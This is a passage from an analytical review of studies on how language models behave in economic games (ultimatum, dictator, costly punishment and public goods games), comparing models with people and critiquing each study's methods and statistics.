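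Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models did not understand the difference between the dictator and ultimatum games. But confusion should lead to about equal offers in both games, and these models offered less when the other player could retaliate. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may treat the dictator game as a question about kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition. That would explain the lower offers, but neither team tested it.

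Small changes to the prompt also affected ultimatum offers. Nine of the ten models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, and seven offered more when told to act like a human. Because no model in this experiment played the responder, the results show only whether a model takes possible punishment by others into account. DeepSeek-R1, for example, might accept one rupee itself even if it expects people to reject that offer.

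### Paying to keep a peer behind

Some models will lower another player's payoff at their own expense when the task looks like a contest. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models from late 2024 and 2025 in what the prompt described as a 100-point evaluation. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could then change its choice after learning that it was ahead or behind, and again after learning the peer's supposed move. In one version the options were:

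| Option | Own points | Peer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

Choosing B over A lowers the player's score by one point and the peer's by six. A sufficiently envious player would do this, since A leaves it two points behind. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this requires $\alpha > 0.5 + 1.5\beta$. A player who chooses C over B gives up two points to extend a lead it already has. Inequality aversion cannot explain that choice, but spite or a wish to win by more could.

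Llama 4 Maverick came closest to spite. In this version it moved from moderate choices to ones that heavily penalized the peer, even when this lowered its own payoff. In another version, a Qwen3 model gave up four points to reduce the peer's score after an aggressive move. This is costly retaliation, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues present it as a single example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout.

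GPT-5 mini is the most useful case, because Araujo and Uhlig also tested it as a responder. It accepted 0.2% of the pie in their test, which implies almost no envy. In a version of this game where option B's payoffs were 4 and 2, it gave up a point to avoid trailing the peer, explaining that option A would leave it comparatively worse off. That choice requires an $\alpha$ above 0.5, so no single value of $\alpha$ fits both results. The model accepted the tiny offer even though rejecting it would have lowered the other player's payoff at a far smaller sacrifice. The most likely reason for the difference is that the evaluation prompt made relative scores seem to matter, in which case the model may have been trying to win a contest, with no wish to harm anyone.

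The models' individual choices are better evidence than the study's summary scores and labels. The "self-first" score rises as a model takes fewer points for itself, so a high score means sacrifice, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues treat it as self-interest. They also call option B cooperative when Mistral Small 3.2 chooses it and a sign of competitive positioning when Claude and DeepSeek do.

### Recalling the experiment

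The models' explanations contain traces of the published literature on the ultimatum game. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the recipient could refuse the dictator's offer, but the dictator would then keep the whole pot. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing by saying it expected the other player to accept. Both reasons suit the more famous ultimatum game, where the proposer needs the offer to be accepted, but here a refusal would have made the dictator richer.

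Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trader's decision about offering a discount. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The models' reasoning suggested that the disguise lowered offers partly because it led them away from the academic literature. But the disguise also changed the recipient from a person to an institutional buyer, so the result doesn't show how much of the earlier generosity came from recalling that literature.

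*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests recall more directly with a set of experiments called SILICA. It covers five kinds of game with published human results: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, public goods with and without costly punishment, one-shot bargaining, a number-choosing game and a game about agreeing on names. SILICA varies details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and also changes the payoffs so that reproducing the famous result is no longer advantageous. Bin Tareaf tested twelve small open-weight models in 9,115 runs. In the dictator game, none came within five percentage points of the human average of 28%.

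In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points out of a possible 100. A responder who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40, while one who repeats the human pattern should accept offers in the thirties. At first each model played both proposer and responder, and seven of the nine never made an offer in the range where these predictions differ. Bin Tareaf therefore added fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer, in both the normal and the altered version.

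| Model and year | What happened when rejection paid 40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B (2025) | rejected offers up to 37, accepted 40 and above |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | threshold rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen3 14B (2025) | threshold rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | acquired a threshold of 30, having had none |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | threshold did not move |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | threshold fell from 50 to 45 |
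| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | threshold fell from 33 to 10 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | accepted every offer in both versions |
| Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | rejected too rarely and erratically to have a threshold |
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5 7B (2024) | threshold did not move; rejected nearly everything in the normal game |

Qwen3 32B's threshold of 30 is the highest offer it rejected. It accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points compared with the guaranteed 40 for rejecting. Qwen3 8B accepted all 540 offers that Bin Tareaf counts, including offers of 10 points. Nine offers with twenty games each make only 360 across the two versions, so the total of 540 presumably includes repeated runs.

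As with the early GPT-3 models, an average rejection rate would hide most of this. R1-Distill rejected six of the nine offers in the altered game, but a model that rejected every offer with a probability of two thirds, whatever its size, would have the same average. Counting correct decisions has a similar problem. Rejecting is correct for the six offers below 40 and makes no difference at 40, so a model that rejects everything scores at least 67% without using the payoffs. Bin Tareaf's cutoff for "follows payoffs" was 70%. A model that accepts everything scores 22% or 33%, depending on whether accepting 40 counts as correct. Those scores are close to the 30% cutoff for "follows script", even though no published result shows people accepting a tenth of the pie when refusing pays four times as much.

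Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3 32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because its threshold is close to a third of the pie, the conventional human figure. But sources differ on that figure. Araujo and Uhlig use 25%, and Polachek and colleagues describe people as often rejecting offers below 20%. Memorisation would also more naturally produce a threshold in the normal game, which the model would have read about, than in an altered one. In a separate check in SILICA, models had to name the game from its instructions, and their success did not predict their behaviour.

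R1-Distill was the only reasoning model in the set, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The contrast between R1-Distill and the other models suggests that reasoning helps a model respond to the payoffs it faces, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model that completed only part of the experiments.

### Where a fair-minded responder would stop

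For a selfish responder, 40 is the right threshold. For a responder who cares about fairness, it depends on what the proposer gets after a rejection, and Bin Tareaf specifies only the responder's 40 points. If the normal rule still applies and the proposer gets nothing, rejecting puts the responder 40 points ahead. Its utility is then $40(1-\beta)$, and the responder accepts an offer of $s$ points when

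$$s \ge \frac{40(1-\beta) + 100\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

Envy raises this threshold and guilt lowers it. The table compares four responders under three possible payoffs for the proposer.

| Responder | Proposer gets 0 | Proposer gets 40 | Proposer gets 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=0$) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Guilt only ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.2$) | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate envy ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$) | 40 | 45 | 40 |
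| Strong envy ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$) | 43 | 47 | 40 |

If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder with a little guilt and no envy would accept everything in the normal game and reject offers up to 30 in the altered one. This matches Qwen3 32B, if its lack of a threshold in the normal game means it accepted everything. Qwen3 14B's threshold moved from 25 to 33, which fits an envy parameter $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a guilt parameter $\beta$ of 0.6. Qwen2.5 7B's threshold moved from 33 to 40, which fits an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Bin Tareaf counts both moves as falling short of what the payoffs require, but an inequality-averse responder could have made them deliberately.

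That doesn't show that these models are inequality-averse, because two free parameters can fit almost any pair of thresholds. Even the fall in Qwen2.5 14B's threshold from 33 to 10 fits if $\beta$ is 2.75, which is absurd for a person but within the range that Cook and colleagues estimated for other models. The altered game therefore identifies models that ignore the payoffs, such as Qwen3 8B, more reliably than it separates recall from a concern for fairness.

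Giving the proposer 60 points after a rejection would better separate the possible explanations. Rejecting would then produce the same split as an offer of 40. Rejecting a lower offer would earn the responder more and leave the proposer with less, while rejecting a higher one would earn the responder less and leave the proposer with more. Selfish, inequality-averse and vengeful responders would therefore all stop rejecting at 40, and none of those motives could produce a threshold of 30 in that game.

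## Paying to punish a cheat in one-shot games

In second-party and third-party punishment games, unlike in the ultimatum game, the model decides whether to pay a stated price to take a stated number of points from a cheat.

### What six points buy

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) includes two games of this kind, along with an ultimatum game and three games about giving. In the second-party game, the model and a partner start with 100 points each. Each can give 50 points, and the other receives double that. The model then reads that it gave 50 and its partner gave nothing, so the model has 50 points and the cheat has 200. The model can remove 30 points from the cheat by spending 6, a ratio of five to one, which still leaves the cheat ahead by 170 to 44.

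In the third-party game, all three players start with 100 points. Participant B takes from participant C, who loses 50 points while B gains 30. The model, as the uninvolved third player, can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. That would leave the model with 94, B with 100 and C with 50, so the penalty cancels B's gain but doesn't compensate C.

The model plays only once, but both prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain", so it could be punishing as a deterrent. Punishing always costs 6 points, so the experiment shows whether a model will pay this small amount, but not the most it would pay.

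### Models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado tested five pairs of models released in 2024 and 2025. Each pair has one model that answers directly and one reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The table shows results from 100 runs per game, with the model that answers directly first in each cell.

| Pair | Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer, out of 100 | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
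|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking | 9.2 / 7.6 | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 10.0 / 21.9 | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 20.1 / 22.1 | 92% / 74% | 97% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off / on | 27.5 / 21.2 | 96% / 57% | 100% / 59% |

OpenAI's o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three games. The difference was significant at the 5% level in the third-party game (p < 0.001) and the second-party game (p = 0.022), but not in the ultimatum game (p = 0.083). Li and Shirado's table marks the second-party difference, and both of DeepSeek's differences in the paid punishment games, as significant at the 1% level, but recalculating from the counts gives p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 for all three.

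The Gemini and Qwen reasoning models also punished less in every game. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models, however, set higher ultimatum thresholds and punished slightly more as observers. The abstract reports that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, but only the second-party results are consistent across all five pairs. Every reasoning model did, however, give less as a dictator and cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. For example, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while o1 cooperated in 16.

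The ultimatum thresholds add several large commercial models to the earlier comparison, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini accepted almost anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would refuse offers below about a fifth of the sum. GPT-4o's average threshold of 10% is well above the 1% that Wang and colleagues found with a similar question, so it seems to depend on details of the prompt or the model version.

### Victims and observers

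GPT-4o almost never punished a partner who had cheated it, but almost always punished a stranger who had cheated someone else. If anger over a personal loss drove punishment, one would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that the offences differ. The partner only fails to give, while the stranger takes points from someone and destroys some of them. The model also has 50 points left when it is the victim and 100 when it is the observer. Li and Shirado did not vary these details separately.

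Inequality aversion explains some of the second-party results. A victim who does nothing trails the cheat by 150 points, and one who punishes trails by 126. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, giving up 6 points to narrow the gap by 24 is worthwhile if the envy parameter $\alpha$ is above 0.25. A responder with that much envy would reject ultimatum offers below about 17%, so the formula predicts that models with higher rejection thresholds will punish here and the others will not.

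Seven of the ten models fit this prediction, if a model counts as a punisher when it punished in more than half its runs. GPT-4o and o1 have low thresholds and rarely punished, while DeepSeek-R1, both Claude models and both Qwen models have higher thresholds and usually did. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini models don't fit. Gemini 2.0 Flash always paid 6 points to take 30 from a cheat, but it would accept an offer of 10 points out of 100, even though rejecting it would take 90 from the proposer. Its choices look more like a response to broken cooperation than to unequal payoffs.

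Inequality aversion works less well for observers. With two other players, the formula averages the comparisons with each of them, and the observer should pay only if

$$4\alpha + \beta > 2.$$

GPT-4o's ultimatum threshold implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.125, so its guilt parameter $\beta$ would have to be above 1.5, which is again in the money-burning range. More plausibly, GPT-4o punished B for taking something from C.

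### Whether reasoning is the cause

Three of the five pairs compare different models, which may differ in training as well as in reasoning. The Claude and Qwen pairs are better controlled because each compares one model with extended thinking switched off and on. With extended thinking on, third-party punishment fell by 41 percentage points in Qwen3-30B but rose by 3 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it was already near the maximum.

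Li and Shirado also manipulated reasoning directly, but only in the public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered in a single step and in 33% when the prompt required 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also lowered contributions sharply. These results are good evidence that reasoning made GPT-4o less generous in that game, but there is no matching test for punishment.

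In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggested that reasoning models may have a zero-sum outlook because some reasoning techniques came from work on games such as poker. That outlook could explain why the models give less, but it should also make them punish more. In the second-party game, punishing takes 6 points from the model and 30 from its partner, so a player who wanted to beat its partner would always punish. Self-interest is a better explanation because it would reduce both giving and punishment.

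The order of the options may also have affected the results. Cooperation and paid punishment were always "Option A", so a model that favoured the first option would seem both more cooperative and more punitive. If reasoning weakened that preference, cooperation and punishment would both decline. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 chose Option A in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but in 90 of 100 second-party games. Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order.

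### When the price of punishment changes

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, varied the price of punishment in a third-party game. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them proposes a split, ranging from 15:15 to 20:10 in his own favour. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. The other player's share doesn't change. Each observer faced all 60 combinations of six splits and ten prices, with a new pair of players every time, so punishing a proposer could not influence his behaviour in later rounds.

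Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2025 versions of o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model once per participant, with a description of that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures. The human participants earned 0.01 yuan per point, so even the most expensive punishment cost them less than 0.1 yuan.

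People punished more as splits became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. Raising the price by one standard deviation, about 2.9 points, cut their odds of punishing by 55%. The odds are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing. All four models punished more than people did. At the same split and price, the odds were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is far higher, which suggests that it almost always punished when splits were unfair.

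The models' punishment jumped when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high as splits became more unequal. Inequality aversion can't easily explain this jump, because moving one point from one player to the other changes the observer's gain from punishing by only $\alpha/2$ points. Punishing a 16:14 split also leaves the two players at 0 and 14, which is much less equal. The models seem to have followed a simple rule of punishing any unequal split.

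The models generally responded less to price than people did, although the two reasoning models responded more than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more. Liu and colleagues plot punishment rates against price but don't list the figures. A related paper, *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used nearly the same game, and its final version, from 2026, reports average punishment rates for ten models, all from 2025.

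| Player | Share of rounds punished |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% |
| People | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |

In Liu and colleagues' version, 10 of the 60 rounds have an equal split. If the mix was the same here, a model that punished every unfair split and no equal one would punish in 83% of rounds. Qwen3-235B Instruct punished at that rate, so it must have punished almost every unfair split, even when doing so used up nearly all its points. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 punished about 95% of unfair splits.

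Lei and colleagues conclude that moderately capable models punish rigidly while the most capable ones show restraint, but the evidence for this is thin. Their rank correlation between ability and punishment is −0.56, which is not significant at the 5% level with only ten models. The four models that punished most often all come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other six come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so differences between developers could explain the pattern equally well.

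*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with the same 60-round design, and its results partly conflict with those of *Outraged AI*. It compared 54 people with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from 2022 to 2024. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair splits at nearly any price. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were among the closest to people, although GPT-3.5 was the least human-like model in *Outraged AI*. Qwen2.5 7B rarely punished at all. The three papers are not fully independent, since Zhen Wu of Tsinghua University is an author of each, and Liu's and Lei's human samples appear to be the same.

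### Does reported emotion drive punishment?

Liu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate their emotions, once after seeing the split and again after choosing. Each time, they rated valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to excited) from −100 to 100. All four models gave more negative valence ratings to unfair splits than people did, with gaps ranging from 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 48 for DeepSeek-R1.

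Among unfair splits, more negative valence ratings were associated with more punishment. With price held constant, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict each choice from the split, the price and the first pair of ratings, and estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. Valence contributed 43% for o3-mini, 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for people. Price contributed 31% for people and between 11% and 28% for the models.

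This is the main support for the claim that models weigh emotion more heavily than cost. However, the figures only show which inputs predict the choice. Valence depends on how unfair the split is, and when two inputs overlap heavily, a classifier can assign the predictive weight to either. A reasoning model may also decide to punish before it writes a rating, in which case the rating could reflect the decision. DeepSeek-R1 did use more emotional words in its reasoning than people used in their explanations, but this is unsurprising because the task asked it to report emotions.

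Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of unfairness passes through reported valence. At an average price, o3-mini was the only model with a larger indirect effect than people (0.078 against 0.028, ignoring the sign). The effect was 0.018 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.005 or less for the other two. It grew with price in the reasoning models but shrank in people. Liu and colleagues interpret this as emotion tipping the models towards expensive punishments. A simpler possibility is that if a model punishes nearly every unfair split when the price is low, its choices vary too little for emotion to explain much until the price rises.

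The causal evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the models played the same 60 rounds without any mention of emotion. Asking for emotion ratings increased punishment. Based on Liu and colleagues' coefficients, it roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

Asking models about emotion therefore makes them punish more, but this doesn't show that emotion causes the punishment. If it did, the question should have the largest effect on models whose emotion ratings are most closely linked to their choices. The effect was instead smaller where the link was stronger. It was smallest in o3-mini, which had the strongest link, and largest in GPT-3.5, which had the weakest. The question may simply suggest to the model that the unfairness deserves a strong reaction.

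Liu and colleagues had a suitable control for part of this problem, a maths task answered on the same kind of grid. People punished more after rating their emotions than after doing the maths, so giving two numbers did not explain the difference. But the paper reports the maths task only for people. It also claims that the second experiment rules out an association copied from training text. This seems wrong, because a model that had learned from stories of angry people taking revenge would also punish more after writing down a negative feeling.

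A more direct test would keep the split and price the same and change only the rating shown to the model as its own. Experiments that assign an emotion in the prompt come closer to this, but the prompt also hints at how an angry player should act.

### Comparing the two experiments

Li and Shirado found that reasoning models often decline to pay even 6 points to punish, while Liu and colleagues found that price had little effect on models' punishment. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues were comparing the models with people. Among the models, the reasoning models responded more to price, and each punished less than the other model from the same company. That matches the direction of most of Li and Shirado's comparisons.

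The price of punishment could explain why DeepSeek's results vary. R1 punished slightly more than V3 when punishment cost an observer 6% of its points, but less when the price ranged from 0% to 90%. A model that punishes when the price is low and refuses when it is high would produce this pattern. But price alone can't explain o1's results, since it declined the cheap third-party punishment in 41 of 100 runs. Running Li and Shirado's games at several prices would test the explanation directly, but nobody has done this.

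The seriousness of the offence probably matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, punished in 97 of 100 runs when participant B took points from C, but in only 36% of rounds in Lei and colleagues' game, where many splits were slightly unequal and punishment was often costly. The model is the same, so the difference must come largely from the task and the prompt, but the offence, the cost of punishing and the wording all differed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

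Researchers have partly tested the other differences between the prompts. Li and Shirado did not ask about emotion, and asking about it is enough to raise punishment. They also gave the models no persona, whereas Lei and colleagues told theirs, "Forget you are an AI model," and instructed them to act on prosocial values. When Liu and colleagues removed the personas, the models' ratings and choices became less like people's. In Lei and colleagues' check, DeepSeek-R1 punished in 79% of rounds at temperatures of both 0 and 1, so temperature seems unimportant here. Li and Shirado left future interaction uncertain, while Liu and colleagues ruled it out. No one has tested whether this difference matters.

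The effect of reasoning is also hard to separate from other differences between models. The two studies share only DeepSeek-V3 and R1, possibly in different versions, and *Outraged AI* compares o3-mini with the much older GPT-3.5. The closest comparison under varying prices is between Lei and colleagues' two Qwen3-235B models. The Thinking version punished in 58% of rounds and the Instruct version in 83%, which fits the idea that reasoning makes a model less willing to pay for punishment. However, Lei and colleagues report only averages over all prices, so it is unclear whether the Thinking version refused mainly the expensive punishments or was less willing to punish at every price.

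## Peer punishment in public goods games

In the punishment games covered so far, one player had clearly done wrong, and the game ended or restarted with strangers after the model's decision. Public goods games with peer punishment are more complicated because each group member can both free ride and punish, and the same group usually keeps playing. A fine in one round can therefore change what people or models do in the next.

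### One round in numbers

Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each and contribute 10, 14, 8 and 11. Each of the 43 tokens in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so each player receives 17.2 on top of what they kept. Player 1 then spends 3 tokens to remove 9 from Player 3, the lowest contributor.

| Player | Contributed | Kept | From the pot | Earnings | After the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
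| 1 | 10 | 10 | 17.2 | 27.2 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 17.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

Before any punishment, the lowest contributor always earns the most, because everyone receives an equal share of the pot. The punishment moves Player 3 from first place to last and lowers the group's total by 12 tokens, from 105.8 to 93.8.

The group recovers the 12 tokens only if contributions rise. Each extra token in the pot adds 0.6 to the group's total, so recovering 12 takes 20 extra tokens. If Player 3 responded by giving 10 instead of 8, that would take ten more rounds. The fine is also much larger than needed to cancel the 1.2 tokens Player 3 gained by giving 8 instead of 10. Player 1 could have done that by spending a single token.

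If Player 1 punished Player 2 instead, that would be antisocial punishment, since Player 2 gave more. Inequality aversion can't explain such a choice, because Player 2 is already the poorest member and the fine would leave Player 1 further ahead.

### Contributions with and without a punishment stage

Bin Tareaf included a punishment stage in SILICA, the set of experiments with small open-weight models from 2023 to 2025. Four copies of one model play ten rounds under the rules above, and each can spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others. The median model punished in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. At that rate, an average agent spends 2.5 points on punishing others and loses 7.5 to fines, which together make up half of its endowment of 20. Each member gains only 12 points per round when a group moves from no contributions to full contributions,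 so this much punishment would use up most of the benefit of cooperating.

Language models seem to need someone to offer them the option of paying to punish a peer. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents that wrote their own rules never proposed such punishment in 30 runs.

Among people, adding a punishment stage usually raises contributions. In SILICA, it lowered final-round contributions by up to 53% of the endowment in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls. The rank correlation across eleven models was −0.84, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings.

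Two models from 2025, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished, and their contributions didn't change. The lack of punishment probably came from equal contributions rather than restraint. In the version without punishment, every Qwen3-14B agent gave exactly half its endowment and every Qwen3-8B agent gave everything. If they did the same when punishment was available, no agent met anyone who gave less than it did. Bin Tareaf excludes comparisons in which the outcome never varies, so these are probably also the two models missing from the nine. The four falls would then come from the nine models that did punish.

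Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of these models respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The punishment stage must have lowered contributions in four models, since nothing else changed between the two versions. But the correlation doesn't show why they fell. Low contributions may have provoked the punishment. Mentioning punishment may also have made some models treat the game as hostile, so that they gave less and punished more. A better test would be whether an agent that is fined gives less in the next round than an otherwise similar agent that wasn't fined.

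Punishment also had little room to help. Without it, five of the eleven models were giving at least 89% of their endowment by the last round. In human groups, contributions typically decline without punishment, and punishment stops the decline. Only Qwen3-32B showed this decline, from 15% of its endowment to nothing.

### Six sizes of one model

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar comparison on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (2024), from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Using a single model family removes differences between developers. The design follows the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues. Teo used the instruction-tuned versions of the models and neutral wording.

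| Contribution in the last round | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 |
| With punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Change | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 |

For comparison, Teo gives a rise of about 12 tokens for humans, from 3.0 to 15.2. This is a high benchmark, since Herrmann and colleagues found no significant gain in five of their cities. These models also could not have matched it, because even the 32B model, which contributed least without punishment, could have risen by at most just under 12 tokens. Still, even slightly effective punishment should have raised contributions, but they fell at every model size.

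The prompts may be part of the reason. People in the original experiment knew the rules from the start, but the agents may not have. Teo states that the paper reproduces every prompt exactly, yet none of the contribution prompts mentions a punishment stage. If agents in the punishment condition saw the same text, the threat of a fine could not have deterred them in the first round. In later rounds, they could have noticed the fines only through lower earnings, and only if the program subtracted the fines before reporting earnings.

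Teo also tested whether the models punished less because the prompt used the word "punishment". Four versions of the prompt described the same action, at the same price, as punishing, deducting, charging a fee or assigning points. The figures in the table above come from the "deduction" version. The changes below are the contributions under each version minus the contributions without punishment.

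| Size | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −2.20 | −3.21 | −3.65 | −1.91 |
| 7B | −1.97 | +0.47 | −2.49 | −2.99 |
| 14B | −2.18 | −4.74 | −6.55 | −1.77 |
| 32B | −0.51 | −2.52 | −2.14 | −0.03 |

Contributions fell least under the harshest label at three of the four model sizes, so the word's unpleasant associations can't explain the fall. Teo attributes the fall to the economic cost of the sanction instead, but that doesn't clearly follow, because the cost was the same under all four labels while the results differed widely. For the 14B model, the best and worst labels differ by 4.8 tokens, more than twice the 2.2 tokens by which the punishment stage lowers contributions in the main comparison. Either the wording matters for some reason other than its harshness, or the averages are noisy, and Teo gives no margins of error for them. The direction of the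 effect is more certain than its size, since 15 of the 16 changes are negative.

### More punishment and more talk

Another way to test a sanction is to keep it available and change how much agents use it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) did this with four language models in a game adapted from Fehr and Gächter. It compared 268 runs of the basic game with matched runs that added one sentence to every agent's profile. In the basic game, agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. That share fell from 88.6% in the first three rounds to 79.2% in the last three, even though agents could punish each other throughout.

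One of the added sentences told agents that they were willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost to themselves. Punishment more than tripled, from 6.7 acts per run to about 22. The share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points, but the average contribution rose by 1.45 credits out of 20. Telling agents that they are willing to spend may itself have led them to contribute more, so the rise in the average doesn't show that the fines worked.

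A sentence telling agents to contribute what they expected others to contribute increased the number of contributors much more. It raised the share of decisions with a contribution by 12 percentage points while punishment fell by 3.6 acts per run, so cooperation in these groups did not depend on more punishment.

Even when cooperation increases, fines can cancel out its benefits. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four 2024 models play the ten-round game together: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some groups, each agent could broadcast a single word, which raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 tokens to 127.5.

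The rules of the game make it possible to estimate how much punishment this involved. If agents contribute a share $c$ of their tokens and nobody punishes, each earns on average

$$10 \times (20 + 0.6 \times 20c) = 200 + 120c.$$

Before punishment, the average agent earns 257.6 tokens at a 48% contribution rate and 285.2 at 71%. Fines and the cost of imposing them must therefore have taken about 73 tokens from the average agent without messages and 158 with them. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so agents spent roughly 1.8 tokens per round on it without messages and 3.9 with them. Both kinds of group ended up with less than the 200 tokens per agent they would have had if no one had contributed or punished.

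Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. The size of the drop is uncertain because agents in another part of the paper earned 211.7 on average in what seems to be the same game without messages, so the 184.4 may be unusually low. The experiment also had no version without a punishment stage, so it can't show how the option to punish affected contributions.

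The amount of punishment is surprising because the prompt gave agents the sole objective of maximising their personal score. However, the punishment-stage prompt also included an instruction to decide whether punishment was "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation", which gave agents a reason to punish that they might not have come up with themselves.

### Who gets punished

Teo measures whom the models punish with a targeting slope. This is the slope $b$ of the line that best predicts the punishment $p_j$ that a member receives from that member's own contribution $g_j$:

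$$p_j = c + b\,g_j.$$

A negative slope means that low contributors receive more punishment, as free riders do in most human groups, and a positive slope means that generous members receive more. In the worked round, the punished member gave the least, at 8 tokens, and the most generous member gave 14. The most generous member would receive about 3.7 more units of punishment than the lowest contributor with the 1.5B model's slope of 0.62, and 1.5 fewer with the 32B model's slope of −0.25.

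| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting slope over the whole game | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Targeting slope in the first round | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 1.04 | −0.30 |
| Retaliation correlation (explained below) | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Models of three sizes punished high contributors more, two showed almost no pattern, and only the largest leaned towards punishing low contributors. Teo warns that the slope changes direction across sizes and varies substantially with the wording, and treats the pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication. The 7B model's slope, for example, was −0.54 in the first round and +0.54 over the whole game.

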